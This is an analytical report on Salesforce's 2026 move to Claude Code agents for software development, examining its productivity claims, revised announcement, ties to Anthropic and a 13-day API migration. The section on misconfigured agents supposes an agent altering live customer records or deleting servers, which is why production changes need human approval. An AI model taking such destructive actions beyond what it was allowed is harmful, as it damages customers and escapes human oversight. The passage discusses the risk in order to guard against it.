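# Salesforce's move to Claude Code agents for software development

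## What Salesforce announced and who was speaking

Salesforce is an American company that sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to track their customers, sales and support requests. It also owns the workplace chat service Slack and sells AI agents to other companies under the name Agentforce. Its revenue reached a record $11.6 billion in the three months to 31 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). About 15,000 engineers build and run its products.

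On 12 May 2026 Salesforce published a post in its online newsroom by Srinivas Tallapragada, its head of engineering, under the title *How the Salesforce Engineering Organization Became Truly Agentic*. Tallapragada wrote that the company had given all its engineers Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, as their main AI agent tool, and had removed the limits on how much they could use it. "Agentic" means here that AI agents do much of the work of software development themselves. They write code, review it, generate tests and manage releases, where earlier AI tools mostly made suggestions to a person. Salesforce gave these headline results, the first four of them for April 2026 against April 2025:

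- Work items (recorded tasks) completed per developer rose 50.8%.
- Pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per developer rose 79%.
- Effective Output, Salesforce's own score for the value of code, rose 151.3%.
- Incidents, meaning failures in running services, fell, on a measure that Salesforce later changed.
- One team moved 33 API endpoints, the addresses at which one program asks another for data or actions, to a new system in 13 days. Salesforce put the same job at 231 person-days by hand.

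Retellings have misreported the last item in two ways. The 231 days are person-days, each the work of one person for one day, though the headline of The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* suggests calendar days. The 13 days were for one team's API migration, which PulseAugur's *Salesforce uses AI agents to slash dev migration time* mistakes for the whole company's switch to Claude Code.

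### One code change, from request to release

Suppose a customer complains that a form in a Salesforce product rejects phone numbers that begin with a plus sign. Someone on the responsible team records the complaint in the team's planning system as a work item, which can be a bug to fix, as here, or a feature to add. An engineer takes the work item and opens Claude Code, which can read and change a codebase (all of a product's source code) and run commands in it. The engineer tells it to make the form accept these numbers.

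Claude Code is an agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps and checks its own results. It searches the codebase for the rule that validates phone numbers, edits the rule, writes a test with some foreign numbers and runs the test. If the test fails, it edits the code again and reruns the test until it passes. A plain chatbot would reply with a few lines of code for the engineer to paste in.

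All of this uses tokens. A token is a unit of text, about a short word or part of one, and Anthropic bills for the tokens that go into the model and those that come out. The model's context is all the text it has available at one moment, made up of the engineer's instruction, the code the agent has opened and the session so far. The phone number fix needs few tokens, but an agent that works through a large codebase for hours needs far more, so a cap on tokens in practice limits how much work an engineer can hand over.

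When the test passes, the engineer submits the change as a pull request for others to review. A reviewer reads it, may ask for a correction, and then merges it into the shared codebase. The fix reaches customers with the next release, and the team marks the work item complete.

This small repair would add one completed work item and one merged pull request to Salesforce's statistics. A much bigger change can add the same amount. In the API migration, for example, a single pull request covered 21 of the 33 endpoints.

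### Three accounts in nine months

The May announcement had a predecessor and a sequel. Tallapragada also wrote the earlier post, *How We Got Our Engineers Using AI — Without Breaking Everything*. It is dated 9 December 2025 in Salesforce's newsroom, although Tallapragada's reference in May to what the company had learned "four months ago" would put it in January 2026.

In December, Salesforce engineers used Claude Code alongside Cursor and Windsurf, coding tools from other companies, and CodeGenie, which Salesforce had built itself. Salesforce presented this variety as a strength because developers could pick the right tool for each task within common security rules. Tallapragada also cautioned that traditional measures, such as lines of code or how often developers save changes, can make a company believe that AI is creating efficiency when it is creating new problems. Five months later,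 he opened his own results with two counts of activity, work items and pull requests, although he called the Effective Output score the most important figure.

By May the emphasis had moved to one tool, Claude Code. Tallapragada described an "organization-wide pivot" and credited the gains to standardizing on Claude Code and removing token limits.

On 9 September 2026, Salesforce published *Pioneering Salesforce Engineering's Agentic Shift: Part 2*, by a different executive, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, president and chief technology officer of product engineering and research. Krishnaprasad wrote about extending the change to 15,000 engineers after a pilot in March, and updated the figures. From July 2025 to July 2026, work items completed per developer rose 90.5%, merged pull requests per developer rose 88.1%, and Effective Output rose 200.3%.

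He also wrote that engineers now had "additional tools to choose from" and that teams "didn't standardize on a single tool". This is hard to reconcile with Tallapragada's earlier crediting of standardization on Claude Code. The three accounts support, at most, the claim that Claude Code became the main tool in the spring of 2026, and none shows that it was ever the only one.

Salesforce compared April 2026 with April 2025, but it piloted Claude Code in March 2026 and rolled it out widely only after that. The full rollout was therefore at most a few weeks old when the company took its April measurements. For much of the year in between, engineers were adopting a range of AI tools. The 79% and the other yearly gains therefore reflect Salesforce's move to AI in general, and the published numbers don't show how much of the gains came from Claude Code.

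### Two versions of the May text

Salesforce revised the May announcement between 12 and 30 May 2026. The newsroom's record of the post still held the original text about two hours after publication, and a third-party website stored a copy with the new wording on 30 May. On Salesforce's own site, the reading list at the end of the September report links to the May post under the new title.

| | Original text | Revised text |
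|---|---|---|
| Title | *How the Salesforce Engineering Organization Became Truly Agentic* | *Pioneering the Agentic Shift Within Salesforce Engineering* |
| On the use of AI | "isn't just using AI. We're running on it." | "is running on AI." |
| Heading of the part on the tool | "Going all in on Claude Code" | "Ramping with Claude Code" |
| Who did the API migration | "the Agentforce Commerce team" | "a product team" |
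| Comment on the migration | "That's not a productivity gain. That's a different way of building software." | "That's a different way of building software." |

Salesforce also replaced the quality figures but kept the productivity figures, as well as the 13 days, the 231 person-days and the claim that the migration went 18 times faster.

The softer heading is the change most likely to mislead, because "ramping" suggests a move still under way rather than the commitment already made that "all in" suggested. The paragraph under the heading is the same in both versions and doesn't support reading the change as a retreat from Claude Code. It says Salesforce had pivoted to Claude Code across the organization, given it to every engineer and removed all token limits.

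The press coverage mixes the two versions less than one might expect. The Decoder worked from the revised text, so its article gives the newer incident figure and doesn't mention the Commerce team.

### Where the numbers come from

Every figure in the May announcement comes from Salesforce. The company built a platform, Engineering 360, that gathers data from hundreds of its internal systems to track security, availability, quality and developer productivity. Tallapragada cited it to support the claim that quality had improved. Salesforce developed the Effective Output score with Stanford University, but applies it to its own code and reports the result itself.

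No outside auditor has checked any of this, and The Decoder noted that Salesforce offered no external audits or independent measurements. The text of the announcement gives percentage changes without the underlying counts, such as how many developers were compared and how many pull requests they merged in each April. Outsiders can check whether the percentages are consistent with one another, but can't recompute them.

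Salesforce's newsroom files the May post under opinion, and the post ends with an invitation to job seekers. Its figures have therefore had less scrutiny than those in audited accounts or in a study with published methods. This is ordinary corporate publishing, though, and it gives no reason to think the figures are false.

Tallapragada, who reported that agents work well inside Salesforce, is also responsible for getting customers to use the agents that Salesforce sells. His full title is president and chief engineering and customer success officer, and Salesforce's biography of him lists "driving adoption of Agentforce" among his duties. Annual recurring revenue from Agentforce and related products had passed $1.5 billion by August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026). Salesforce (2026) opened its results that month by describing itself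 as "the world's #1 AI CRM".

### The ties to Anthropic

Salesforce and Anthropic are customers of each other. Salesforce pays for its engineers' use of Claude. Kelly (2026) reports in *‘We’re delivering a dynamic interface that thinks, reasons, and acts’* that Anthropic uses Salesforce as its preferred CRM and relies on Slack for internal communication. Anthropic also helped with the rollout; Krishnaprasad wrote that the two companies jointly ran the training and support for Salesforce's engineers.

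They also sell products together. In August 2026 they announced Claudeforce, a partnership that lets Claude work with a company's Salesforce data under that company's own permissions and rules. Salesforce's *Claudeforce* (2026) describes a plugin with 37 packaged skills for salespeople, which was then in a pilot with customers. It also lists earlier joint work, including Claude in Agentforce, an assistant in Slack named Claude Tag, and Slack Code, for which Claude was a launch partner. Slack Code gives engineering teams Slack channels where people and agents write, review and release code together, so by August Salesforce was selling a tool for the kind of work that Tallapragada had praised in May.

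Salesforce also owns a valuable stake in Anthropic. In the quarter to 31 July 2026, it recorded a $2.61 billion gain on investments, which Constellation Research attributes largely to that stake. Salesforce's total net income for the quarter was $3.53 billion. The investment predates the May announcement. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a quarterly gain of $811 million from it. The evidence for when Salesforce first invested is weaker. Rory Galvin, who founded a consultancy for Salesforce customers, writes in Navirum's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) that Salesforce's venture arm first backed Anthropic in early 2023.

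As a seller and a shareholder, Salesforce gains when other companies believe that Claude's agents work, which is a reason for caution about its figures. But it also pays for the tokens it uses, and would hurt itself if it let flattering statistics guide that spending. By September, Krishnaprasad was writing at length about how to reduce it. This gives some reason to think that Salesforce wants accurate measurements for its own use, but a company can measure carefully in private and still choose which results to publish.

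Tallapragada acknowledged some problems. He wrote that the instruction files that orient Claude to a codebase vary widely in quality between teams, that a misconfigured agent can do more damage than a tool that only makes suggestions, and that Salesforce does not yet know how junior engineers will become senior ones if AI takes over much of the entry-level work. These admissions make the announcement more believable than a pure advertisement, but he gave no numbers for them, and every number he published was favorable.

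## How software is built with agents at Salesforce

In agentic development, an engineer gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent works toward it in a loop until it has a result that a person can accept or reject. On each pass through the loop, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent gathers context, takes an action and verifies the result. The outcome of each step determines the next, and a single task can take dozens of steps. The agent consists of a model, which does the reasoning, and a program called a harness, which supplies the tools and manages the text available to the model. Claude Code is a harness that runs Claude models.

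The phone number repair described earlier would go differently with other kinds of AI help. With code completion, the engineer would find the rule and start typing, and the tool would suggest the next few lines based only on the file on the screen. With a chat assistant, the engineer would have to paste in the code from the chat, run it, and copy any error message back. A fully autonomous system would pick up the customer's complaint, repair the form and release the repair without human approval.

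| | Who starts the work | Who writes the code | Who checks it | Who decides that it ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Engineer | Engineer, with suggested lines | Engineer, then a reviewer | People |
| Chat assistance | Engineer | Model, in pieces that the engineer pastes in | Engineer, then a reviewer | People |
| Agentic development | Engineer, or a trigger such as a failed test | Agent | Agent, then a human reviewer | People |
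| Fully autonomous operation | Software | Agent | Agents | Software |

How closely an engineer supervises an agent depends partly on settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the engineer can leave the agent alone for much longer.

Some people at Salesforce use a stricter definition. In *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, published on Salesforce's engineering blog in June 2026, Pack separates "AI-assisted coding", which helps a developer produce code, from "Agent Coding", in which the developer designs a system of agents with defined roles and checks. An engineer who spends the day with a single Claude Code session is doing agentic development by Anthropic's definition but is still at an early stage by Pack's. Salesforce's productivity figures don't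 separate such engineers from colleagues who run teams of agents.

### The tools before Claude Code took over

At the end of 2025, Salesforce gave its engineers several AI tools because no single one suited all its teams, some of which wrote Java on Oracle systems and others .NET on Windows or Python on Linux. That December, Dieken, Salesforce's chief availability officer, described how engineers used the tools in *How AI-Enabled Tooling Boosted Code Output 30%*. They generated code and tests with Cursor and Windsurf. Claude Code, which Salesforce later made its central tool, had the fairly narrow job of automation and scripting. CodeGenie, the in-house tool, drafted the groundwork for tests so that engineers could concentrate on the difficult cases.

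Cursor was adopted more widely. In an undated customer story, Cursor said that 75% of Salesforce's engineering organization had adopted it and that thousands of engineers used it daily. The story is an advertisement, but it quotes Shan Appajodu, a Salesforce senior vice president, on how the tool spread. Junior engineers took it up first. Many of them had started work during the pandemic without experienced colleagues beside them, and they used Cursor to understand existing code. Senior engineers began with tedious jobs and moved on to harder ones as they came to trust it.

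By December, over 85% of eligible engineers used an AI development tool every week, according to Dieken. In May, Tallapragada gave a figure of over 90%, but he said the company had reached it before switching to Claude Code, so it can't be counted as a result of the switch. The figure is also a poor measure of how much work the tools did, since an engineer who accepted one suggested line a week would count as a weekly user.

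To apply common controls to its many tools, Salesforce adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source framework for connecting AI systems to tools and data, and built a gateway on top of it. When an agent needs to read a bug report or query a database, it goes through the gateway, which lists the available tools, enforces permissions and keeps a record for audits. Salesforce also ran an internal marketplace of AI configurations it had vetted.

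Before the spring of 2026, Salesforce had a few agents working in the background. One looked for code that lacked tests, wrote the tests and submitted them as pull requests for people to review. Another, available in more than 1,000 Slack channels, helped with planning and with investigating bugs. That spring, agents moved from side jobs like these into the main work of writing software.

### From 200 engineers to 15,000

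The pilot ran for 30 days in March 2026. It involved over 200 of the eventual 15,000 engineers, in about 44 teams from 10 product clouds (Salesforce's name for its product lines). Salesforce chose a varied group that included both skeptics and enthusiasts, with some working on new codebases and others on old, heavily interconnected systems. Krishnaprasad wrote that the pilot had to establish whether engineers could trust Claude Code on the systems that customers depend on, and whether the organization could adapt to the change quickly.

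Salesforce's pilot included skeptics and maintenance teams, which makes it a better test than a pilot made up of volunteers. But Salesforce has published no results from it and has not mentioned a comparison group, so outsiders know only that its managers were pleased with it.

The release to all engineers followed, and by 12 May Tallapragada had announced that it was complete. Salesforce relied on "champions", engineers who shared what they had learned with other teams, and leaders repeated the message at every meeting. Krishnaprasad called this "a genuine operating expectation". High use under those conditions is weak evidence that engineers would have chosen the tool themselves.

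Salesforce then challenged every engineering team to achieve "exponential productivity" in 90 days. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each period, but Krishnaprasad didn't give a factor, a starting level or a measure. He said the target was deliberately too big for teams to reach by speeding up their existing routines. Teams that missed it were "revealing the real bottlenecks", such as approval chains and dependence on other departments. The challenge may be a sensible way to find obstacles, but it isn't evidence of productivity, because Salesforce counted both success and failure as useful and didn't report how many teams succeeded.

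To describe how far engineers had come, Salesforce used a scale of nine stages, which it called the Agent Coding Maturity Curve. Pack explained them:

1. Tool euphoria: an agent writes working code in seconds, and the developer judges it by its best moments.
2. Everything becomes code: developers automate checklists and one-off analyses, sometimes where the real problem is an unclear requirement.
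3. Skills proliferation: developers write and share reusable instructions for agents, many of them untested.
4. Reliability reckoning: developers notice that the agents' code ignores the system's architecture and that its tests prove too little. Confidence drops.
5. Standardized tooling and workflows: the organization tests the shared instructions and keeps those that work.
6. Agent team orchestration: one developer runs teams of agents on parallel parts of a large job.
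7. Manager of agent managers: a command center tracks the teams and alerts the developer when they need a decision.
8. Scheduled and event-driven coding: a failed test or a new bug report sets agents to work, and they pause for review before going further.
9. Trusted automation and autonomy: agents carry the work from the trigger to a finished change, which a person then reviews.

The company aimed to get all its engineers to stage 6 or beyond. The stages are Pack's own model, based on personal experience, internal data and conversations with nearly 100 developers. Krishnaprasad claimed that the difference between basic and advanced use "shows up in the productivity data", but he published neither productivity figures by stage nor the number of engineers who had reached stage 6.

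Many engineers disliked the curve at first. They worried that it would keep moving, so that someone would always be at the bottom however much they improved. The worry has some basis, since Pack's article describes stage 9 as the farthest point anyone had reached so far and predicts that this will soon change. Krishnaprasad answered that engineers should see the curve as a map of the whole organization's progress, not a ranking of individuals.

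By late July, Salesforce's learning team had cut the nine stages to four levels because it reasoned that people can act on only four or five steps at once. Mann lists them in *How Salesforce Built an Agentic Engineering Enablement Strategy* as AI-Assisted, AI-Validating, AI-Orchestrating and AI-Native. An engineer moves up by learning to check the AI's output, then to coordinate several agents, and finally to turn personal methods into standards for others. Mann insisted that the levels were never a scoring system, but Krishnaprasad wanted managers to ask each engineer "Where are you on the curve", and engineers who hear that from their own manager may reasonably suspect they are being scored.

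### One invented task, step by step

In this invented example, a team has to add a preferred language to every customer record so that automatic emails go out in that language. The parts of Salesforce's development process that the task passes through are real.

An engineer opens Claude Code in the product's codebase. Claude Code first loads CLAUDE.md, a text file of the team's standing instructions. This team's file explains how to run the tests, how to name new fields, and that every change to the customer database needs a script that can reverse it. Because the file takes up context in every session, Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* recommends keeping it under 200 lines. It also suggests adding a convention once Claude has got it wrong twice.

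The engineer describes the outcome and asks for a plan. In plan mode, Claude Code can explore the codebase but can't edit the product's code. The plan doesn't assign existing customers a language, so the engineer adds that they should get the language of their account.

Next, Claude Code loads a skill, a file of instructions for one kind of job, in this case adding a database field. Only a short description of each skill takes up context until the skill is needed, so a team can keep many skills without using much context. Everything in CLAUDE.md, by contrast, is always in context.

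This skill came from a shared library called the Salesforce Foundation Plugins. A plugin is a package of skills and other extensions that engineers can install together. The library is meant to fix the disorder of Pack's third stage, in which newcomers can't tell useful skills from bad ones. Tallapragada wrote that the curated skills improved accuracy and reliability at lower cost on an internal benchmark, but didn't give the scores.

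The agent now needs to find every place where the product sends email. It starts a subagent, a helper with its own context, which reads 60 files and returns a list of seven places. Only the list is added to the main session's context, not the contents of the 60 files.

The rest of the work divides into the database, the settings page and the emails, which suits an agent team. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an agent team as several Claude Code sessions that share a list of tasks and can message one another. Each agent changes its own working copy of the codebase, so none overwrites another's files. A fourth agent checks the results, since Pack recommends that no agent be the only judge of its own work. Pack has used up to twenty agents to build forty features across fourteen working copies, then one agent to check everything and another to combine it.

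Pack also calls agent teams "non-negotiable" for serious work of this kind. By Pack's account, Salesforce's goal of stage 6 for everyone therefore depends on a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental and leaves switched off by default.

Halfway through, the agent working on the emails finds a template with no translations and stops. The engineer, who has two other jobs running, sees this on the orchestration layer, a system for following many agents at once. Salesforce engineers built it on their own initiative because no vendor offered quite what they needed, and it spread through the whole organization. Anthropic now has something similar, and the screen in its *Agent view* sorts sessions by whether they need input, are still working or have finished. Krishnaprasad didn't describe the Salesforce system in enough detail to compare the two.

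The engineer decides that the untranslated email should go out in English. The agents finish the change, run the tests and fix any failures. The API migration team relied on the same cycle. The change then becomes a pull request, which a human reviews.

Suppose the team's CLAUDE.md gave an outdated test command that skipped the email tests. The agents would report that everything had passed, and every later session would repeat the mistake until someone corrected the file. The quality of these files therefore matters, and Tallapragada admitted that it varies widely between teams. Making the files longer is not a solution, because Anthropic warns that unnecessary text can make Claude less effective. Because of this variation, the company-wide averages may combine teams that gained a great deal with teams that gained little, and Salesforce has not published how much the gains vary.

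### What a misconfigured agent can do

The language task shows why Tallapragada worried about misconfigured agents. An agent needs a database to test the new field, and its settings normally direct it to a test copy. If someone has left the details of the live customer database in those settings, the test command changes real records. A chat assistant would only have printed the command, giving the engineer a chance to notice the wrong database address.

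Claude Code can run any command the engineer could run from a terminal. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the engineer can undo a bad edit. These copies can't undo actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

Anthropic describes an instruction in CLAUDE.md or in a skill as "a request, not a guarantee", because the model may misinterpret it. A rule that must always hold belongs in a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point and can block the action. Salesforce's gateway also works outside the model and can block a request regardless of the agent's instructions.

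Dieken wrote in December that caution was also needed because the same input to an AI model doesn't always produce the same output. An agent might shut down servers when a service needs more of them, or delete a group of servers instead of repairing it. Salesforce therefore did not let AI make changes on its own to production systems, the ones that serve customers. Dieken expected automation to increase but wrote that such changes would always need explicit human approval.

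In May, Tallapragada added that Salesforce had built security guardrails into its agents' workflow and was "investing hard" in protecting the rest. He didn't specify the guardrails, so outsiders can't judge how well they match the risk.

### How much of the process moved to agents

The Decoder reported that Salesforce had moved its entire development organization to agentic work. This is right about access, because every engineer got Claude Code. Tallapragada went further and wrote that agentic tools were "driving the software development lifecycle." According to Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, that lifecycle has six stages in most companies: planning, design, building, testing, deploying and maintaining. The evidence that agents took over is much stronger for some stages than for others.

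The evidence is strongest for building and testing, where Salesforce has described actual projects, especially the API migration. In planning, agents help with work that people still direct. Dan Fernandez, a Salesforce vice president, described a planning command in the company's developer tools that asks what the user wants to build and how it should work before any coding starts. Engineering Leadership's *3 Key AI Trends and How Salesforce Engineers use AI* (2026) reported this from a Salesforce conference in April. For deployment, Tallapragada listed "managing deployments" among the agents' tasks, which fits Dieken's rule only if a person still approves each release. Tallapragada didn't mention any change to the rule.

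People also continued to decide whether to accept code. Every pull request at the company requires human review, according to Salesforce's *The AI Native Engineer*. In January, Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* presented the company's AI review tool as support for human reviewers, who were struggling with the volume of code. The January article and Dieken's rule predate the switch to Claude Code, so they aren't evidence of what happened afterward. Pack's article came after the switch, and even the ninth and most autonomous stage it describes ends with a person reviewing the finished work.

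The process around coding changed more slowly than the coding itself. In Krishnaprasad's account of the 90-day challenge, Salesforce still had many of its old procedures in the summer of 2026, including approval chains and waits for other departments. Anthropic's playbook, published that August, describes the same problem at companies in general.

Claude Code was the "primary" tool, but not the only one. In April, the month Tallapragada's figures come from, Fernandez told Engineering Leadership that engineers could use Claude Code, Cursor or anything else they liked. He compared the choice to programmers' old argument over the text editors Vim and Emacs, in which neither side is right. By September, Krishnaprasad was defending variety as a policy. He argued that no organization should assume it will always use one model or provider, so the systems around the model should make it replaceable.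 He named no other models or coding agents, and did not say how much of the work still went through Claude.

Much of what the teams had built could still be used after such a swap. Skills and CLAUDE.md files are mostly plain text, and Claude Code can already read AGENTS.md, the corresponding file for other coding agents. Agent teams are a feature of Claude Code alone, so engineers who had organized their work around them would have more to rebuild. Mann's team left tools out of its four levels because, Mann wrote, a framework tied to one product would need rebuilding as soon as the tools changed.

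## An API migration in 13 days against an estimate of 231 person-days

Salesforce's Agentforce Commerce team had to move 33 API endpoints to what the company called a new "cloud-native architecture". Each endpoint handles a particular kind of request. For example, when a customer opens the shopping cart in an online shop that runs on Salesforce's software, the shop's website sends a request to one endpoint on Salesforce's servers and gets back a list of items, their prices and a total. Other endpoints might handle payments, shipping costs or discount codes. "Cloud-native" usually means that software is split into small services that run on shared cloud machines, so a company can update one service, or run more copies of it, without changing the rest. Salesforce didn't describe the old or new system any further, or say what the 33 endpoints do.

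Moving the cart endpoint would start with its schema, which defines the fields in a request or a reply. The old reply might give the total as text, "19.99 EUR", where the new system expects a number of cents and a separate currency code. An engineer matches the fields one by one, rewrites the code behind the endpoint, writes tests for it and updates the documentation that other developers rely on, then repeats nearly the same work for 32 more endpoints.

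### From written rules to five pull requests

The team first wrote rules for migrating an endpoint in Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting) and added reference implementations, which are finished examples for the agent to follow. One rule might be that every price becomes a number of cents, with the cart endpoint as the example. The team built this framework with Claude's help, so the agent may have drafted some of its own instructions.

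The agent then repeatedly built, validated and fixed the code, with no engineer stepping in between rounds. Salesforce didn't list the validation checks. The team ran several of these migrations at once in isolated environments.

Reviewers commented on the pull requests, and the team used their comments to update the rules. If a reviewer saw that the cart code mishandled the yen, for example, which has no cents, a new rule would prevent the same mistake in every later endpoint. Salesforce says accuracy kept improving and the code was almost ready for production.

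All 33 endpoints went into five pull requests. The largest held 21, and the other four averaged three each. These sizes are consistent with a team testing its rules on small batches before doing the bulk of the work, but Salesforce didn't give the order of the pull requests. It also didn't say how long anyone spent reviewing the largest one.

### What 100% test coverage leaves open

Salesforce reported 100% test coverage for the pull request with 21 endpoints and gave no figure for the other 12. Coverage is normally the share of the code that runs at least once during the tests. For example, if a few lines of code make shipping free for orders of 50 euros or more, one test with a 60-euro order and one with a 40-euro order run every line. Coverage would be 100% even if the code wrongly charged for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, or if the tests never compared the result with the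 right answer.

Test coverage also can't reveal missing code, because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run. If the old endpoint rejected air shipments of batteries and the agent left that rule out, the new code could still have full coverage.

This is a realistic worry. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), Alves, Politowski and Montandon had Claude Code move 12 features of a shopping-mall management system from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, to C#. As at Salesforce, the agent had written instructions and an isolated environment for each piece of work. Alves, who maintains the old system, listed 331 of its business rules and database operations and checked whether the new code reproduced each one. The agent got 231 right, left out 94 and implemented six badly. In one case the new code saved purchase requests correctly but never sent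 the email asking a manager to approve them, although the agent had been given the old code for that step.

The agent in that study did each migration in one pass without human feedback, so its 30% failure rate is weak evidence about Salesforce's endpoints, which went through several rounds of review. The kind of failure is more worrying, because a reviewer reading new code can easily overlook a missing rule. Sending the same requests to the old and new endpoints and comparing the replies would be a good safeguard, but Salesforce hasn't said whether the team did this.

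### The same 13 days with 1, 4 or 18 engineers

The "Eighteen times faster" figure compares person-days of labour with calendar days. Salesforce estimated the manual work at seven person-days per endpoint, or 231 person-days for all 33 endpoints, and dividing 231 by the 13 calendar days the migration took gives 17.8. Comparing labour with labour would require multiplying the 13 days by the number of engineers who worked on the migration, which Salesforce has never published.

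| Engineers, full time for 13 days | Labour used | 231 divided by labour used | Time for the same team by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 person-days | 17.8 | 231 days |
| 4 | 52 person-days | 4.4 | 58 days |
| 18 | 234 person-days | 0.99 | 13 days |

The last column assumes that the engineers could divide the endpoints evenly. With one engineer, the agents cut the labour about 18-fold, and with four, about 4.4-fold. With 18, they saved no labour, because 18 people working by hand would also have finished in 13 days.

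Eighteen engineers would be a lot for 33 endpoints. A single engineer is also hard to believe, partly because Salesforce refers throughout to a "team". Data from the research group Epoch AI allow a rough comparison. It rated the daily work of 41 collaborators on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the hours of effort it represented. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of their working days reached 24 hours of effort or more, up from 1.0% at the end of 2025. One engineer doing the whole Salesforce migration would have needed to produce about 142 hours of effort a day for 13 days, and even four engineers would have needed about 36 hours each per day. Repetitive endpoints should go faster than the varied work on Codex, so this comparison doesn't rule out any team size, but it makes the higher ratios look doubtful. Teams of three to eight people would still give large savings, between 5.9-fold and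 2.2-fold.

The labour saving could be larger than the table suggests, depending on some of the missing details. If the 13 days include weekends, the team worked only nine or ten days, and four engineers would have cut the labour about sixfold. The engineers may also have done other work while the agents ran. Four engineers working half time for 13 working days would have used 26 person-days, cutting the labour about ninefold.

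The saving could be smaller, since Salesforce didn't say whether the 13 days include writing the rules. If two engineers had spent ten working days on the rules beforehand, that would add 20 person-days and reduce the saving for a team of four from 4.4-fold to 3.2-fold. Counting all 20 against one migration would be a little harsh if the team can reuse the rules.

Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) confused the units too. It described the migration as most of a year's work for a team, but four engineers would finish 231 person-days of work in less than three months. The article also said the migration itself caused fewer incidents than a traditional effort, but Salesforce's incident figures cover the whole engineering organization.

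### A migration that nobody did by hand

Salesforce never ran the migration manually, so the 231 person-days are only an estimate of the effort it would have taken. The Decoder called it an "original estimate", but Salesforce didn't say who made it or whether it predated the work.

The flat rate of seven days per endpoint also looks suspicious because people get faster at repetitive work with practice. If the first three endpoints took seven days each and the remaining 30 took four, the total would be 141 person-days, and a team of four using agents would have cut the labour 2.7-fold. The seven days may already be an average that allows for practice, but Salesforce didn't explain the figure.

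Engineers facing 33 similar jobs might also write a script. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration of C++ projects to a new build system, the software that turns source code into a running program. For 1,877 of the tasks, the old configuration files were uniform enough for an ordinary program to convert without AI. Salesforce's endpoints were probably less regular because they involved application code, but a script for the schemas alone could have removed some of the manual work.

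Shore (2026) points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that software teams nearly always underestimate how long work will take, except when they pad their estimates for political reasons. If Salesforce's engineers made the usual mistake, the manual job would have taken longer than 231 person-days and the real saving would be larger. That depends on when they made the estimate. A team that will have to meet a deadline has a reason to be optimistic, but one explaining its success afterward may be inclined to overestimate how long the manual job would have taken.

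### How well developers judge their own speed

The best-known evidence on this kind of misjudgment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

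The slowdown is out of date, since the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The size of their misjudgment is more useful. They thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated the benefit by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a 4.4-fold saving to about threefold, but it couldn't account for an 18-fold saving.

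METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now appeared to save the returning developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include no saving at all. They were also probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and those tasks would have shown the largest gains.

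*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers could tell which tasks AI would help with more, even if they were poor at judging how much.

Much larger savings appear when people choose what to give the agent. In a note on its own staff's work in January 2026, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven people. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results, which implied time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treated those figures as a soft upper limit, partly because the model's estimates of the time without AI were usually higher than people's own. Salesforce's ratio of 18 is above that range. The person with the largest saving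 ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one, so parallel work may also explain part of the migration team's speed.

Surveys give figures in between. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about their own work, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. A speedup overstates the gain in value if some of the work wasn't worth doing before AI. This matters less for the API migration, since Salesforce presumably needed all 33 endpoints moved.

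The tools have kept improving since Salesforce's migration. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the change of model alone. A team repeating the API migration at the end of 2026 might therefore take less than 13 days, at least for the part the agents do.

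### Which migrations suit agents

METR's trials covered ordinary development work, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The API migration was better suited to an agent because it consisted of many similar parts, the old endpoints showed what the new ones had to do, and automatic tests could catch many mistakes without a person. An unclear request for a new feature has none of these advantages, and the hard part is often finding out what the customer wants.

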